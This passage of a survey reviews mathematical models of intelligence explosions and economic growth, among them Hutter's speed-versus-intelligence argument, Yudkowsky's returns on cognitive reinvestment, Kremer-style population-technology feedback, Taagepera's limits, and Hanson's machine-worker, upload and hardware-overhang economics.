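Kurzweil's data also can't distinguish hyperbolic growth from double exponential growth, because they consist of only three rounded doubling times. He reports that computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by about 2005. If those periods are evenly spaced, the doubling times fall along a straight line that reaches zero half a century later, as they would in hyperbolic growth. In a double exponential, the doubling time would shrink by a constant ratio, and the middle figure would be about 1.7 years instead of 2.

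### Faster minds, more minds or better minds

Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil all wrote about intelligent machines, but none of their equations has a variable for intelligence. Solomonoff's c is the number of researchers of roughly human ability. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's equations, W is knowledge about building computers, and V is computer speed, which Moravec combines with memory and Kurzweil measures per unit of cost. Vinge's 1993 essay was about minds creating still more intelligent minds on ever shorter timescales. Moravec turned this idea into equations, but he represented the more intelligent minds as faster computers.

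The AI theorist Marcus Hutter distinguished faster thinking from greater intelligence in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012). He imagines a society of artificial minds living in a simulated world on computers whose power increases hyperbolically. If the extra power speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice no change within their world and become no more intelligent. They could experience an endless future in a finite amount of outside time, while the outside world appeared to them to slow to a halt.

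If the extra power goes into adding minds that run at the old speed, each individual's intelligence stays bounded. A larger society may make more inventions per year, and one could regard it as a single organism, but Hutter isn't convinced that this organism's intelligence would explode. Ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, but it is not obvious that the effect continues without limit, and he sees no clear tendency for decisions to improve as more individuals take part.

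The remaining possibility is to speed up a mind while its environment stays the same. The mind can then think longer about each observation, which should lead to better decisions, though there may be a limit to what anyone can learn from limited information. Many AI algorithms give better answers when they have more time, but in complicated learning problems they tend to level off below the best possible answer. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) recounts the computer scientist Toby Walsh's argument that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks.

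Hutter does not claim a sharp boundary between speed and intelligence, but his distinction limits what the earlier models can support. A very large x or V would show only that computation was cheap or fast. Solomonoff's conclusion about research also assumes that ten thousand copies of a capable machine do the work of ten thousand scientists, which is plausible but is about the number of researchers. A conclusion about minds far beyond human ones needs a different assumption about how more computation affects the quality of thought.

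Such an assumption requires a scale for intelligence, and Hutter shows that the choice of scale can create a singularity. A best possible way of playing chess exists, although no computer can calculate it in practice. If this perfect play has intelligence 1 and the best program at time t has intelligence t, programs improve steadily and reach perfect play at t = 1, with no explosion. If the same programs are scored by 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score, the best program's score is 1/(1 − t), which grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite at t = 1. The best program reaches perfect play at the same time on either scale, but only the second scale gives perfect play an infinite score.

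For intelligence in general, Hutter favours a measure he developed with Shane Legg. It defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gives every agent a score between zero and one. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, but no computer can run it exactly. Hutter thinks the maximum score does not necessarily rule out an intelligence explosion, because a tiny advantage near the top might decide who controls everything else, and because nobody knows where humans stand on the scale. If they stand very low, a rise towards the maximum could still look like an explosion to them.

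He concludes that hyperbolic growth in computing would inevitably bring a speed explosion, but not necessarily an intelligence explosion.

### The missing model of an intelligence explosion

Sandberg suggested that the "notable lack" of intelligence-explosion models might be the field's most important problem, because superintelligence could change humanity's situation more than anything else. He suggested it might also be the hardest, because a model seems to require a general understanding of superhuman minds, or at least some bound on their abilities and growth rates.

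Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes this passage and tries to state the missing problem precisely. He distinguishes this problem from models of a general economic speed-up, such as the economist Robin Hanson's, in which copied human minds make the economy grow much faster but no mind is smarter than a human. Yudkowsky's central unknown is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much additional thinking an AI gains when it uses its thinking to get more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms.

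He illustrates the question with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, at Chicago in 1942. The key number was k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. With k below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows exponentially. In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay, and without these k would have been below 1. Had k been 1.0006 from the immediate neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of the process therefore depends on the time between generations as well as on k. A constant k above 1 with a constant delay gives exponential growth, so an explosion in this sense doesn't need a finite-time singularity.

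Yudkowsky then describes three positions on k for self-improving AI.

If k is well below 1, self-improvement dies out. The argument for this outcome is that the difficulty of most search problems grows exponentially, so an AI that invests an amount of work w in itself gains only log w. With w = 1,000, the first round gains 6.908 units. Reinvesting them raises the total gain to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

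If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually accelerates a world economy that has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and no single machine matters much. Yudkowsky attributes this view loosely to Hanson.

If k is far above 1 on short timescales, one system could improve greatly by rewriting its software or acquiring existing hardware, before anyone had built a new chip factory. Yudkowsky supports this by pointing out that the evolution from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He also notes that humans have never been able to use their discoveries to make their brains larger or faster.

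The two papers disagree about the role of better algorithms, which matters for any future equation. Hutter finds an intelligence explosion implausible on a fixed amount of computing, even with better algorithms. In Yudkowsky's scenario, better algorithms are one way it could begin.

The historical evidence that Yudkowsky collects does not follow a single growth law. Giving a fixed chess program exponentially more computing power produces only a steady rise in its rating. But programmers have found much better chess algorithms. Deep Rybka 3 reached a rating of 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power of Deep Blue, which was rated around 2,700. Yudkowsky treats both findings as true, since they measure returns on different investments, computing power in one case and algorithm design in the other.

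Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to Kurzweil's forecasts. By his account, he asked Kurzweil in 2001 why a chart of Moore's law continued on the same trend after computers had become a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil answered that it would take superintelligent machines to keep the trend going, and suggested that progress might get harder as fast as the machines got better at it. Yudkowsky saw no reason for the two rates to match. Chips improve because engineers work on them, so faster engineers should speed up Moore's law.

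In Solomonoff's notation, Kurzweil's answer requires A to fall exactly as fast as c rises. The formula behind the forecasts in Kurzweil's 2005 appendix likewise does not change when machines become able to do the research, because its only variable is the calendar year. He fits it to computing power per dollar, and it gives a thousand-dollar computer the power of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049.

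Yudkowsky proposes modeling the causes of a trend instead of the trend itself, an approach he calls microfoundations. For chess, such a model would describe a program's strength as a function of its computing power and the time engineers have spent improving it, and then describe what the engineers' intelligence contributes. Each side in the dispute could then write down its curve for returns on reinvestment and identify which historical observations would refute it. He leaves those curves as an open problem.

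## Models that couple population, technology and resources

In Solomonoff's feedback loop, machine researchers made computing cheaper, so the same money could buy more of them. The economist Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, described a similar loop with people in place of machines. Better technology feeds more people, who have more ideas for improving it. Kremer wanted to explain why the growth rate of the human population had risen along with the population itself for most of the past million years.

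Economists call this an endogenous growth model, because people inside the model produce the technology. Sandberg's survey gives it in a slightly altered form, which Johansen and Sornette had used in 2001. Let L be population, A the level of technology and Y total output, with

Y = Y₀(AL)^(1 − α)

The exponent is there because of land, which does not appear in the formula itself because its amount is fixed. The constant α, between 0 and 1, measures how much scarce land limits output. With α = 1/3, doubling the population raises output by only 59%, so income per person falls by about a fifth.

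Kremer adds two assumptions. Income per person, Y/L, stays at a fixed subsistence level, because population rises whenever income is higher and falls whenever it is lower. And technology grows in proportion to population:

A′ = BLA

The reason for this equation is that any number of people can use an idea once someone has thought of it. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone benefits from each one.

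Setting Y/L to a constant gives L^α ∝ A^(1 − α), and therefore L ∝ A^((1 − α)/α). The growth rate of population is then (1 − α)/α times the growth rate of technology, which is BL. So

L′ = [B(1 − α)/α]L²

This is the power law with a growth exponent of 2, so it reaches infinity in a finite time. This happens only when both halves of the model are combined. With a fixed population, A′ = BLA gives exponential growth in technology. If technology grows at a constant rate regardless of population, population also grows exponentially. The invented example below uses α = 1/3, starts population and technology at 1, and has technology initially growing by 0.05% a year.

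| Quantity | Assumption | Year 500 | 900 | 990 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Population fixed | 1.28 | 1.57 | 1.64 | 1.65 |
| Population | Technology grows at a constant rate | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | 2.72 |
| Technology | Both equations together | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10 | infinite |
| Population | Both equations together | 2 | 10 | 100 | infinite |

Kremer takes L to be the number of people who share a pool of ideas, which need not be the population of one country. This is his reply to the objection that populous countries are often poor and invent little. Belgium is richer than Zaire despite having fewer people, because Belgians can use technology invented elsewhere.

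He also considers that poverty may make people less inventive. A sudden rise in population would then slow technological progress, but only if each person's chance of inventing something increased faster than the cube of income (again with a land share of one third). The long-run result still holds even then, because population in the model grows only in response to better technology, so income per person, and therefore inventiveness, stays constant.

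### When ideas get harder to find

Kremer's research equation assumes that researchers never duplicate one another's work and that each invention raises technology by the same percentage. A more general equation, which he takes from the economist Charles Jones, drops both assumptions:

A′ = BL^λA^φ

Here λ is the crowding exponent, which is below 1 when researchers duplicate work, and φ measures only the direct effect of existing technology on further discovery. With a fixed number of researchers, the equation reduces to the single power law, and a negative φ means that they add less technology each year than the year before.

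With income still at subsistence, L ∝ A^((1 − α)/α), and substituting this gives

A′ ∝ A^(φ + λ(1 − α)/α)

Technology therefore blows up if

φ + λ(1 − α)/α > 1

With α = 1/3 the condition is φ + 2λ > 1, which is easy to meet. If λ = 1 and φ = −0.5, each doubling of technology cuts what a researcher adds per year by 29%. The combined exponent is still 1.5, and the blow-up happens because the number of researchers grows more than fast enough to compensate. If φ = 0, only severe crowding, with λ at or below 1/2, prevents the blow-up. Ord makes the general point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that modellers often restrict the direct exponent to 1 or less, but another factor that grows with technology can raise the effective exponent above 1.

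Jones argued for φ below 1 because productivity growth had been steady or falling since the Second World War while population kept rising. His equation gives steady growth when population grows at a constant rate n, independently of technology. The growth rate of technology, BL^λ/A^(1 − φ), is constant only if its numerator and denominator grow equally fast, which requires technology to grow at the rate λn/(1 − φ).

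Kremer used this result to estimate both exponents. He assumed that technology now grows by 2% a year while population in the economies that do most of the research grows by 1%, so λ/(1 − φ) = 2. For earlier history he required the growth rate of population to be proportional to its size. These two conditions give φ = 2/5 and λ = 6/5. (In Kremer's own version, technology multiplies the whole of output, not just the contribution of labour, so 1/α replaces (1 − α)/α in the condition above.) The same research equation produces an explosion while population follows technology, and steady 2% growth once population stops following technology.

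These estimates are based on two rounded figures and a guess about land. With this value of λ, each researcher is more productive in a larger population, which is the opposite of crowding. The economist Simon Kuznets argued for such an effect in 1960, citing the concentration of innovation in cities, and Kremer's general equation allows for it.

Kremer could not have estimated both λ and φ from population history alone, because that history fits equally well if people contribute nothing to technology (λ = 0) and technology speeds itself up with φ of about 4. He rejected this alternative because technology had roughly doubled since the war, and with φ = 4 that doubling would have made it grow eight times as fast. He rejected every φ above 1 for a similar reason. Growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century, and with φ above 1 it should have risen by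 even more during the twentieth, but it did not.

### The subsistence assumption

When φ is at or below 1, the blow-up depends on population growing whenever technology allows, and as fast as it allows. The subsistence level is the income at which births balance deaths, so it need not be near starvation and may differ between countries. But any income above that level must immediately lead to a larger population.

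If L′ ∝ L², where L is population, the population growth rate is 1/(T − t), which is 2% a year fifty years before the blow-up date T and 10% a year ten years before it. In *Michael Kremer's population-breeds-ideas model*, a chapter of lecture notes, Groth (2014) concludes that this process must stop long before T because births cannot keep up. Output then grows faster than population, and income rises permanently above subsistence.

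Any limit on the rate of population growth removes the infinity here, as it does in a single equation, because a finite number of researchers cannot make technology infinite when φ is at most 1. Copyable minds might multiply much faster than people, but a fixed limit on their growth rate would also remove the infinity.

Richer people have tended to have fewer children, so Kremer's full model makes population growth depend on income. Growth is negative when people are very poor, peaks at a middling income and then declines. He lists several reasons for the decline, including that higher wages make time spent on children more expensive and that parents invest more in each child's education.

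The feedback between population and technology eventually ends because the population growth rate has a peak. While incomes are low, a larger population speeds up technology, so population must grow still faster to hold income steady. People have to be slightly richer to multiply that fast, so income rises slowly. Eventually the required growth rate exceeds the peak. Income then rises faster, which lowers population growth and speeds up income growth further. In Kremer's model, rising prosperity thus lowers birth rates without any shortage of food or land.

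What follows depends on φ and on how many children very rich people have. Here λ is positive.

| φ | Population in the long run | Technology in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Levels off | Exponential growth |
| 1 | Grows at a constant rate | Double exponential growth |
| Between 0 and 1 | Levels off | Grows as a power of time, at a falling percentage rate |
| Between 0 and 1 | Grows at a constant rate n | Exponential growth at a rate of λn/(1 − φ) |

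The second row is the same double exponential as Kurzweil's, with population as the resource that grows regardless of knowledge. Kremer also allows for population to shrink towards zero if births stay below deaths at high incomes. None of these paths becomes infinite at a finite date. Kremer's statistical tests support the explosive equation for most of history, but the feedback behind it stops once prosperity no longer leads people to have more children.

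### Capital instead of people

Growing stocks of laboratories and equipment could take the place of a growing population. Suppose that the number of workers is fixed, that the economy saves a constant share of its output as new capital, and that research uses capital too. If K now stands for capital, the equations are

K′ = aK^γA^(1 − γ)

A′ = bK^κA^φ

where γ is the exponent of capital in production, κ is its exponent in research, and a and b are positive constants. With γ and φ below 1, neither equation explodes alone. If technology stood still, each extra machine would add less output than the last and the growth of capital would slow down. If capital stood still, the growth of technology would slow down in the same way.

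Dividing one equation by the other eliminates time:

dK/dA = (a/b)K^(γ − κ)A^(1 − γ − φ)

Integrating this shows that, once both quantities are large, K grows in proportion to A^ω, where

ω = (2 − γ − φ)/(1 + κ − γ)

The research equation then becomes A′ ∝ A^(φ + κω), and a little algebra shows that its exponent exceeds 1 exactly when

φ + κ > 1

The explosion may still be slow. With φ = κ = 0.6 and γ = 1/3, the sum is 1.2, well above the threshold, but capital lags behind technology and the combined exponent is only about 1.1. If technology initially grows by 3% a year along this path, the blow-up occurs a little over 300 years later.

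Sandberg cites this model as "SS96", but his bibliography gives that label to a 1996 physics article by Saleur and Sornette on complex exponents in disordered systems. He also cites that article for a different model, where it fits better. The capital equations and the condition are in Johansen and Sornette, whose wording Sandberg follows closely. They credit the general framework to mainstream growth theory, specifically Paul Romer's 1990 article on endogenous technological change, and say that their exposition follows David Romer's textbook *Advanced Macroeconomics* (1996).

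Johansen and Sornette then let population grow again by assuming it stays proportional to capital. A′ becomes proportional to A^(2 − γ), so technology blows up for any φ below 2 − γ, even a strongly negative one. They take this as a sign of how powerful the interplay of several growing quantities can be. They justify the proportionality by Kremer's assumption of fixed income per person, but in their equations income per person rises as A^(1 − γ). Population growth speeds up with it without limit, so the result has little bearing on a world where population growth has an upper limit.

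### Korotayev's equations and the global brain

The anthropologist Andrey Korotayev drops the assumption that population adjusts instantly. In the equations that Sandberg reproduces from a 2007 chapter, population follows a logistic curve whose ceiling is proportional to technology, and technology grows as in Kremer's simple model:

L′ = a(bA − L)L

A′ = cLA

In Korotayev's model, population would level off at bA if the technology level A stopped rising. This ceiling rises because people invent things, whereas Johansen and Sornette assumed that the ceiling was a power of population.

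The equations have an exact solution that blows up at a date T:

L = 1/[c(T − t)] and bA = (1/c + 1/a)/(T − t)

Population and its ceiling go to infinity together, with population staying at a fraction a/(a + c) of the ceiling. If population starts at a different fraction, it moves towards this one. For example, if a is nine times c, population settles at 90% of what technology could support as both grow to infinity.

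A delay in population growth is not enough to prevent the blow-up in Korotayev's model, because the model has no maximum birth rate. As technology improves, the gap between the population, L, and its ceiling, bA, widens, and the growth rate, a(bA − L), rises with it.

Francis Heylighen used these equations in 2007 in an argument about a "global brain", a worldwide network of people and machines that would act as a single organism. He reasoned that competition for scarce resources favours technologies that do more with less. Such technologies reduce friction in moving goods, energy and information, so people can control longer chains of cause and effect. He also relied on stigmergy, in which individuals influence one another indirectly by changing a shared environment, as ants do with scent trails. Someone who publishes a solution saves others from finding it themselves, and a better medium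 for publishing speeds up further improvements, including improvements to the medium itself.

Heylighen knew that world population had fallen behind the hyperbolic curve since the 1970s. He thought Korotayev's model still applied, because parents were having fewer children, who lived longer and were better educated. Each person would then contribute more to technology, and A would matter more than L in the second equation. He expected these trends to produce a global superorganism relatively soon.

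The equations give Heylighen only limited support. If population L levels off, A′ = cLA makes technology A grow exponentially, and its growth rate stops rising. The rate would keep rising only if better education raised c as technology improved, which amounts to giving A an exponent above 1. Kremer had already rejected such exponents because income growth had not sped up enough in the twentieth century. Neither equation contains a variable for how people are organised, so the case for a superorganism would have to rest on Heylighen's verbal argument about media and coordination.

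### Taagepera's limits

The political scientist Rein Taagepera had published a fuller model in 1979, and it includes what the later ones lack: a maximum rate of population growth and resources that can run out. With the letters changed to match those above, the version in Sandberg's survey is

L′ = k₀[1 − e^(−aA^n)][1 − L/M]L, where M = fA^qR/(R + C)

A′ = h[L/(U + L)]^mA

R is the stock of nonrenewable resources, M is the number of people that technology and resources can support, and the other letters are constants. Taagepera tried two formulas for each person's yearly use of resources, one for a society that learns to recycle nearly everything and one for a society whose consumption per person merely stops rising. Each part of the model changes behaviour at some threshold.

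| Part of the model | At first | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Population growth rate, k₀[1 − e^(−aA^n)] | Rises as A^n | Levels off at k₀ |
| Technology growth rate, h[L/(U + L)]^m | Rises as L^m | Levels off at h once L is far above U |
| Ceiling on population, M | Set by technology alone | Falls along with R once R is far below C |
| Resource use per person, with recycling: dVA/(V + A)² | Rises with A | Falls towards zero once A is above V |
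| Resource use per person, without recycling: dA/(V + A) | Rises with A | Levels off at d |

At the start population and technology are low and resources are plentiful. If population is also well below M, the equations reduce to L′ ∝ A^nL and A′ ∝ L^mA. Taagepera (2014), in *A world population growth model*, eliminates technology from this pair and obtains

L′ ∝ L^(m + 1)

which is hyperbolic growth for any positive m. If only the number of innovators matters, m is 1, and if they also stimulate one another it is larger. The exponent n has dropped out, and so has A itself, so nobody needs to measure technology in order to fit the population curve. Should population press against its ceiling instead, L is proportional to A^q and the growth law has the same exponent, m + 1.

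The model does not require inventions to spread instantly. Taagepera points out that they only had to reach the main population centres of Eurasia in much less time than the population took to double. After the year 400, the doubling time was about a thousand years.

How the hyperbolic phase ends depends on which threshold comes first.

If resources run short while population and technology are still low, M falls. Population levels off and then probably declines.

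If technology passes V first, resource use per person stops rising or begins to fall, and hyperbolic growth continues until it reaches one of the other limits. A growing population will eventually exhaust the stock if resources are not recycled. With recycling, total use falls only if technology grows faster than population.

If population passes U while resources remain plentiful, additional people no longer speed up invention. Technology then grows exponentially at the rate h, and because the growth rate of population rises as A^n, population grows double exponentially.

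Sandberg also groups the threshold where population growth nears its maximum, k₀, with the recycling case. But the equations do not allow hyperbolic growth past that point. Population can then grow no faster than exponentially, so the double exponential phase must end there too. The maximum also keeps the model free of infinities. Taagepera still expected crises, because growth could change from one kind to another very quickly.

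By 2014 Taagepera considered the direct link from technology to population growth the weak point of his simplified equations. He now thought that technology should first raise the number of people the Earth can support, and that population should grow towards that number, as in Korotayev's model. He also set an upper limit on that number because dry land is finite. Ten billion people would have 1.5 hectares each, including Antarctica. The revised equations have no simple solution, but in the long run population settles at the limit and technology, which still grows at a rate proportional to L^m, keeps growing exponentially.

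## Economic models in which minds can be copied

In Kremer's model, the feedback between population and technology ends because births cannot keep up. Machines that do skilled work would not have this limit, since a new one needs only hardware and a copy of the software. Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked in AI research for nine years, wrote several of the models in Sandberg's survey relevant to copyable minds. Two simpler models in the survey show how much can happen without increasing returns.

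### Growth and takeover without increasing returns

The economist Wassily Leontief described an economy as a set of industries that buy from one another. In the version that Sandberg gives, X(t) lists the output of every industry in year t. A table of numbers, A, records what each industry uses up to make one unit of its product. A second table, B, records the equipment and buildings it needs for each unit. Households receive what remains:

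Y(t) = X(t) − AX(t) − B[X(t + 1) − X(t)]

The last term is the new equipment for next year's larger output. If households take nothing and the economy reinvests everything, Y(t) is zero and

X(t + 1) = B⁻¹(1 − A + B)X(t)

(The survey has a minus sign before the last B, which must be a mistake.) Suppose a single industry uses up half a unit of its own product for every unit it makes, and needs five units of equipment for each unit of yearly output. The other half-unit goes into new equipment, which is enough to make another tenth of a unit, so output grows by 10% a year. With many industries, there is normally one mix of outputs at which they all grow at the same rate.

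This growth is exponential because doubling every input doubles output and no input runs short. A real economy can't sustain 10% growth forever through reinvestment, partly because no industry produces workers. If one did, the economy could expand labour like any other product.

The other model, which Sandberg calls a linear takeover, doesn't require exponential growth. Following a sketch by Yudkowsky, he assumes that human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises linearly, as a + bt. Suppose people range from 95 to 105 on some scale, and machines start at zero and gain a point a year. Machines would spend 95 years below every human, then pass all of them within the next ten. Sandberg adds that people notice differences near the human level more easily than differences far below it, so steady progress could look like a long standstill followed by a leap.

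He regards Hanson's model of machine intelligence as an economic version of this takeover, in which machines become cheaper than human workers.

### Hanson's machine workers

A later review, *Economic growth under transformative AI*, observes that most of the models in Sandberg's survey do not spell out how AI would fit into standard economics. Hanson's does. He announced it in September 1998 as *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* and then changed the title to *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Output is

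Y = AL^αK^βM^γ

where A is now the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education. In this formula, more of one input makes the others more valuable, so ordinary computers raise the demand for workers. But L is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. Hanson wanted conservative estimates, so he gave the three inputs together diminishing returns. He also let technology, human population and computer prices follow fixed trends, whatever happened to the economy.

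A computer loses value as prices fall, so it has to earn enough to cover that loss as well as interest. If prices halve every two years and the interest rate is 5%, a $1,000 machine must earn about $400 a year. While a machine worker would have to earn more than a human's wage, nobody builds one, and wages rise with output per person. Once hardware is cheap enough, investors build machine workers until the wage equals what a machine has to earn. From then on, wages fall as fast as computer prices.

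Let a be the growth rate of technology, n that of the human population, and p the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson's steady growth rates are then

(a + αn + γp)/(1 − β − γ) before machines replace workers

(a + (α + γ)p)/(1 − β − α − γ) afterwards

He set α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, with technology growing by 1% a year, population by 1.5%, and computer prices halving every two years. Growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year. About a factor of five comes from the numerator, because labour now gets cheaper as fast as computers do, and the other factor of two comes from the denominator, because the economy can now produce labour.

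| Version of the model | Output doubles in | Human wages |
|---|---|---|
| No machine workers | 16 years | Rise with output per person |
| Machine workers | 18 months | Halve every two years |
| Machine workers, with α, β and γ 20% larger | Under 6 months | Halve every two years |
| Machine workers, but people still earn 5% of output in jobs only humans can do | 27 months | Rise with output per person |

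After ten years at 45%, output is 90 times as large, the wage is 1/32 of what it was, and there are about 2,900 times as many workers, nearly all of them machines.

The tenfold increase in growth depends on computers continuing to get cheaper. If their price stopped falling just as machines replaced people, the second formula would give a growth rate of 4.3%, the same as before the change. Hanson's result therefore comes from combining copyable workers with something like Moore's law.

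In the basic model, machines suddenly become able to do every job. Hanson also tried a version with a continuous range of jobs, in which people have a larger advantage in some than in others and machines first take over those where it is smallest. If the human advantage is three times as large in the 75th-percentile job as in the 25th, computer prices halve every two years, and output per person grows by 22% a year, machines could still go from doing a quarter of the jobs to three quarters in four years. Wages eventually fall in this version too, unless the human advantage in the last remaining jobs has no upper limit and rises fast enough.

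### When copying leads to a blow-up

An invented case with simpler numbers separates the effect of copying from the effect of cheaper hardware. Capital receives 30% of output, labour 60% and land 10%, and the amount of land is fixed. Once hardware does the work of labour, a constant share of output pays for it, and each dollar buys more of it as its price falls. The number of machine workers therefore grows at the growth rate of output, g, plus p. Capital grows at the rate g, so

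g = a + 0.3g + 0.6(g + p)

which gives

g = (a + 0.6p)/0.1

If the number of human workers is fixed instead, the labour term disappears and g = a/0.7. The table assumes that technology grows by 1% a year.

| Yearly fall in hardware price | Growth with fixed human labour | Growth with machine labour | Output then doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 10% | 7 years |
| 10% | 1.4% | 70% | 1 year |
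| 35% | 1.4% | 220% | 4 months |

In the first row, copying alone makes growth seven times as fast, because only land still limits growth. The result is sensitive to land's share. If land received 20% and labour 50%, growth in the second row would be 30% instead of 70%.

All these rates are constant, so the growth is exponential. A blow-up requires technology to speed up as the number of minds increases. Suppose that the price of hardware is constant and that machine workers also do research, according to the equation that Kremer took from Jones, A′ = BL^λA^φ. In the first row of the table, output and the number of machine workers both grow ten times as fast as technology. So L ∝ A^10, and

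A′ ∝ A^(φ + 10λ)

Technology blows up if φ + 10λ > 1. In Kremer's model of subsistence farmers, with a land share of one third, the condition was φ + 2λ > 1. Copyable researchers make this condition much easier to satisfy. Even if each doubling of technology cut a given research staff's yearly progress to an eighth (φ = −3), technology would still blow up with a crowding exponent of λ = 0.5. The condition is the same if the economy invests a fixed share of its output, though the blow-up is slower.

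Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, relates this feedback to past growth. Over the last 10,000 years, labour, capital and technology all increased as output rose, and growth accelerated. Labour stopped increasing in response to output when birth rates fell, but machines that substitute for workers could restore the link. Davidson defines "explosive growth" as more than 30% a year, which does not require a blow-up.

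In Hanson's model, a small shift of output from human labour to machines can greatly speed up growth. In one variant, technology improves with total past production, and computers get cheaper as the economy makes more of them. He chose the strength of both effects to match an economy that doubles every 16 years. Moving 0.9% of output from human labour to machines then cuts the doubling time to 13 months. Moving 1% makes the growth rate rise continually instead of holding steady.

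Sandberg writes that variations like this one leave Hanson's essential conclusions unchanged. Growth is still fast in all of them, but learning by doing can turn exponential growth into accelerating growth, and the fall in wages reverses if there are jobs that only humans can do.

### Hanson's two modes of growth

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) asked what any new technology would have to do to make the economy grow very fast. Growth needs investment, so he looked at the return people require before they save. He put the compensation they want for waiting at 3% a year. They also want a higher return when consumption is growing, because people who expect to be richer later are less willing to give something up now.

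Let s be the fraction of capital that goes into making more capital, and i the fraction of a project's return that reaches the investor. The rest goes to others, such as firms that copy a new product. With Hanson's standard assumption about risk, his equations give

total growth = s(3% − n)/(i − s)

where n is again population growth. His values for 1995 are s = 34%, i = 50% and n = 1.4%, which give growth of 3.4% a year. At s = 45%, growth would be 14%, and at s = 49% it would be 78%.

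In the first mode, s is well below i, and better technology mainly leads people to save more while returns change little. In the second mode, s is close to i, so saving can hardly increase further, and growth can become very fast if technology offers enough good projects.

Hanson estimated that s/i had risen from 34% in 1825 to 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. If the ratio kept rising linearly, it would reach nearly 100% around 2150. This date is more tentative than most in this literature, because Hanson inferred the ratios from growth rates using the model itself, and the model does not require them to rise linearly. He called a singularity on this schedule possible but not obvious.

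A single invention could bring the fast mode sooner only if it greatly raised the return on the least profitable project that people still undertake. Making a few projects very profitable would not be enough, because competitors would race to be first and start each project as soon as it earned a normal return, which would use up the extra profit. Hanson doubted that one technology could apply broadly enough. Machine workers are perhaps the best candidate, since nearly every project needs labour.

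### Brain emulations

In the essay *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) had already described one kind of machine worker, a brain emulation he called an upload. He considered what would happen if people learned to make uploads before they could write human-level AI. Engineers would model small units of a brain, such as cells or synapses, and reproduce how they connect. They wouldn't need to understand how the whole brain thinks, just as programmers can move software to a new kind of computer without understanding what it does.

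His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, who would start with no possessions and perhaps owe money for her new brain and body. The lawyer may accept if she thinks the copy could repay the debt and still have a life worth living. The copy needs no upbringing or training, and can receive the same offer. If even a few uploads keep accepting, the wages of contract lawyers fall close to the lowest that any of these uploads will work for. Copies of one person could then make up a large part of the profession.

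In an interview for Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans?*, Hanson broke this wage down into the cost of renting and running the hardware, a share of the training cost, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. For example, $1 million of training adds only $10 per worker if 100,000 copies share the cost.

Copies would fill jobs gradually, because someone has to lend the money and build the hardware, and many jobs take time to learn from co-workers. Early uploads would also work mainly with ordinary humans, so running them much faster might not be worth the expense. The upload population would stop growing when wages no longer covered an upload's costs, or earlier if no capable upload thought another copy worthwhile. Hanson expected this reluctance to weaken, because the uploads most willing to work for low pay would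 make the most copies and pass on their values. In his later book *The Age of Em*, most emulations are copies that exist only for a short task.

### When the hardware comes first

In Hanson's growth model, machine workers appear as soon as hardware is cheap enough for them to compete with people, rather than on a particular date when someone invents machine intelligence. But the software might not exist by then. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined an argument, found in Moravec, Solomonoff and Vinge, that hardware with the power of a human brain will become cheap within several decades, that the software will follow within another two decades, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

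Critics usually attack the second step. Sandberg's summary of the talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), partly agrees with them. Better hardware had helped in fields such as chess and computer vision, but better software had often brought larger gains. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable increase in machine intelligence. Progress may depend on rare insights and on experiments that have to be done one after another. In that case, 10,000 researchers working for a year probably couldn't match 1,000 working for ten.

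The singularity could be more sudden if software takes longer to develop than hardware. If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing power its builders can afford. They can't run many copies until hardware improves, so the explosion begins at roughly the pace of Moore's law. If software is the obstacle, hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. When they find them, they can immediately use the spare computing power, called a "hardware overhang", to run many copies or much faster ones. If the price of computing halves every two years and the software comes 20 years after the hardware, a budget that would once have run one AI can run 1,024. Salamon (2011) likewise said that copies can multiply until they fill the available hardware.

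Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue for a singularity that is both late and smooth. He considered a sudden one more dangerous, because societies would have little time to prepare and the first developers would have strong incentives to neglect safety. The overhang also applies to emulations if neuroscience is the obstacle. Hanson had already warned in a 1994 essay that delaying uploads could make their arrival more sudden, since the supporting technologies would be more mature.

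The early half of the argument assumes that creating an AI takes about as much computing power as running it. If creating it takes far more, the builders can run many copies as soon as they finish, even with no overhang. In Hanson's model, an overhang would make the number of workers jump at first, but the number would then grow at the same rate as without an overhang, unless the new minds sped up technology. They might do so without new chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines AI systems that improve software on existing hardware.

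### Bottlenecks

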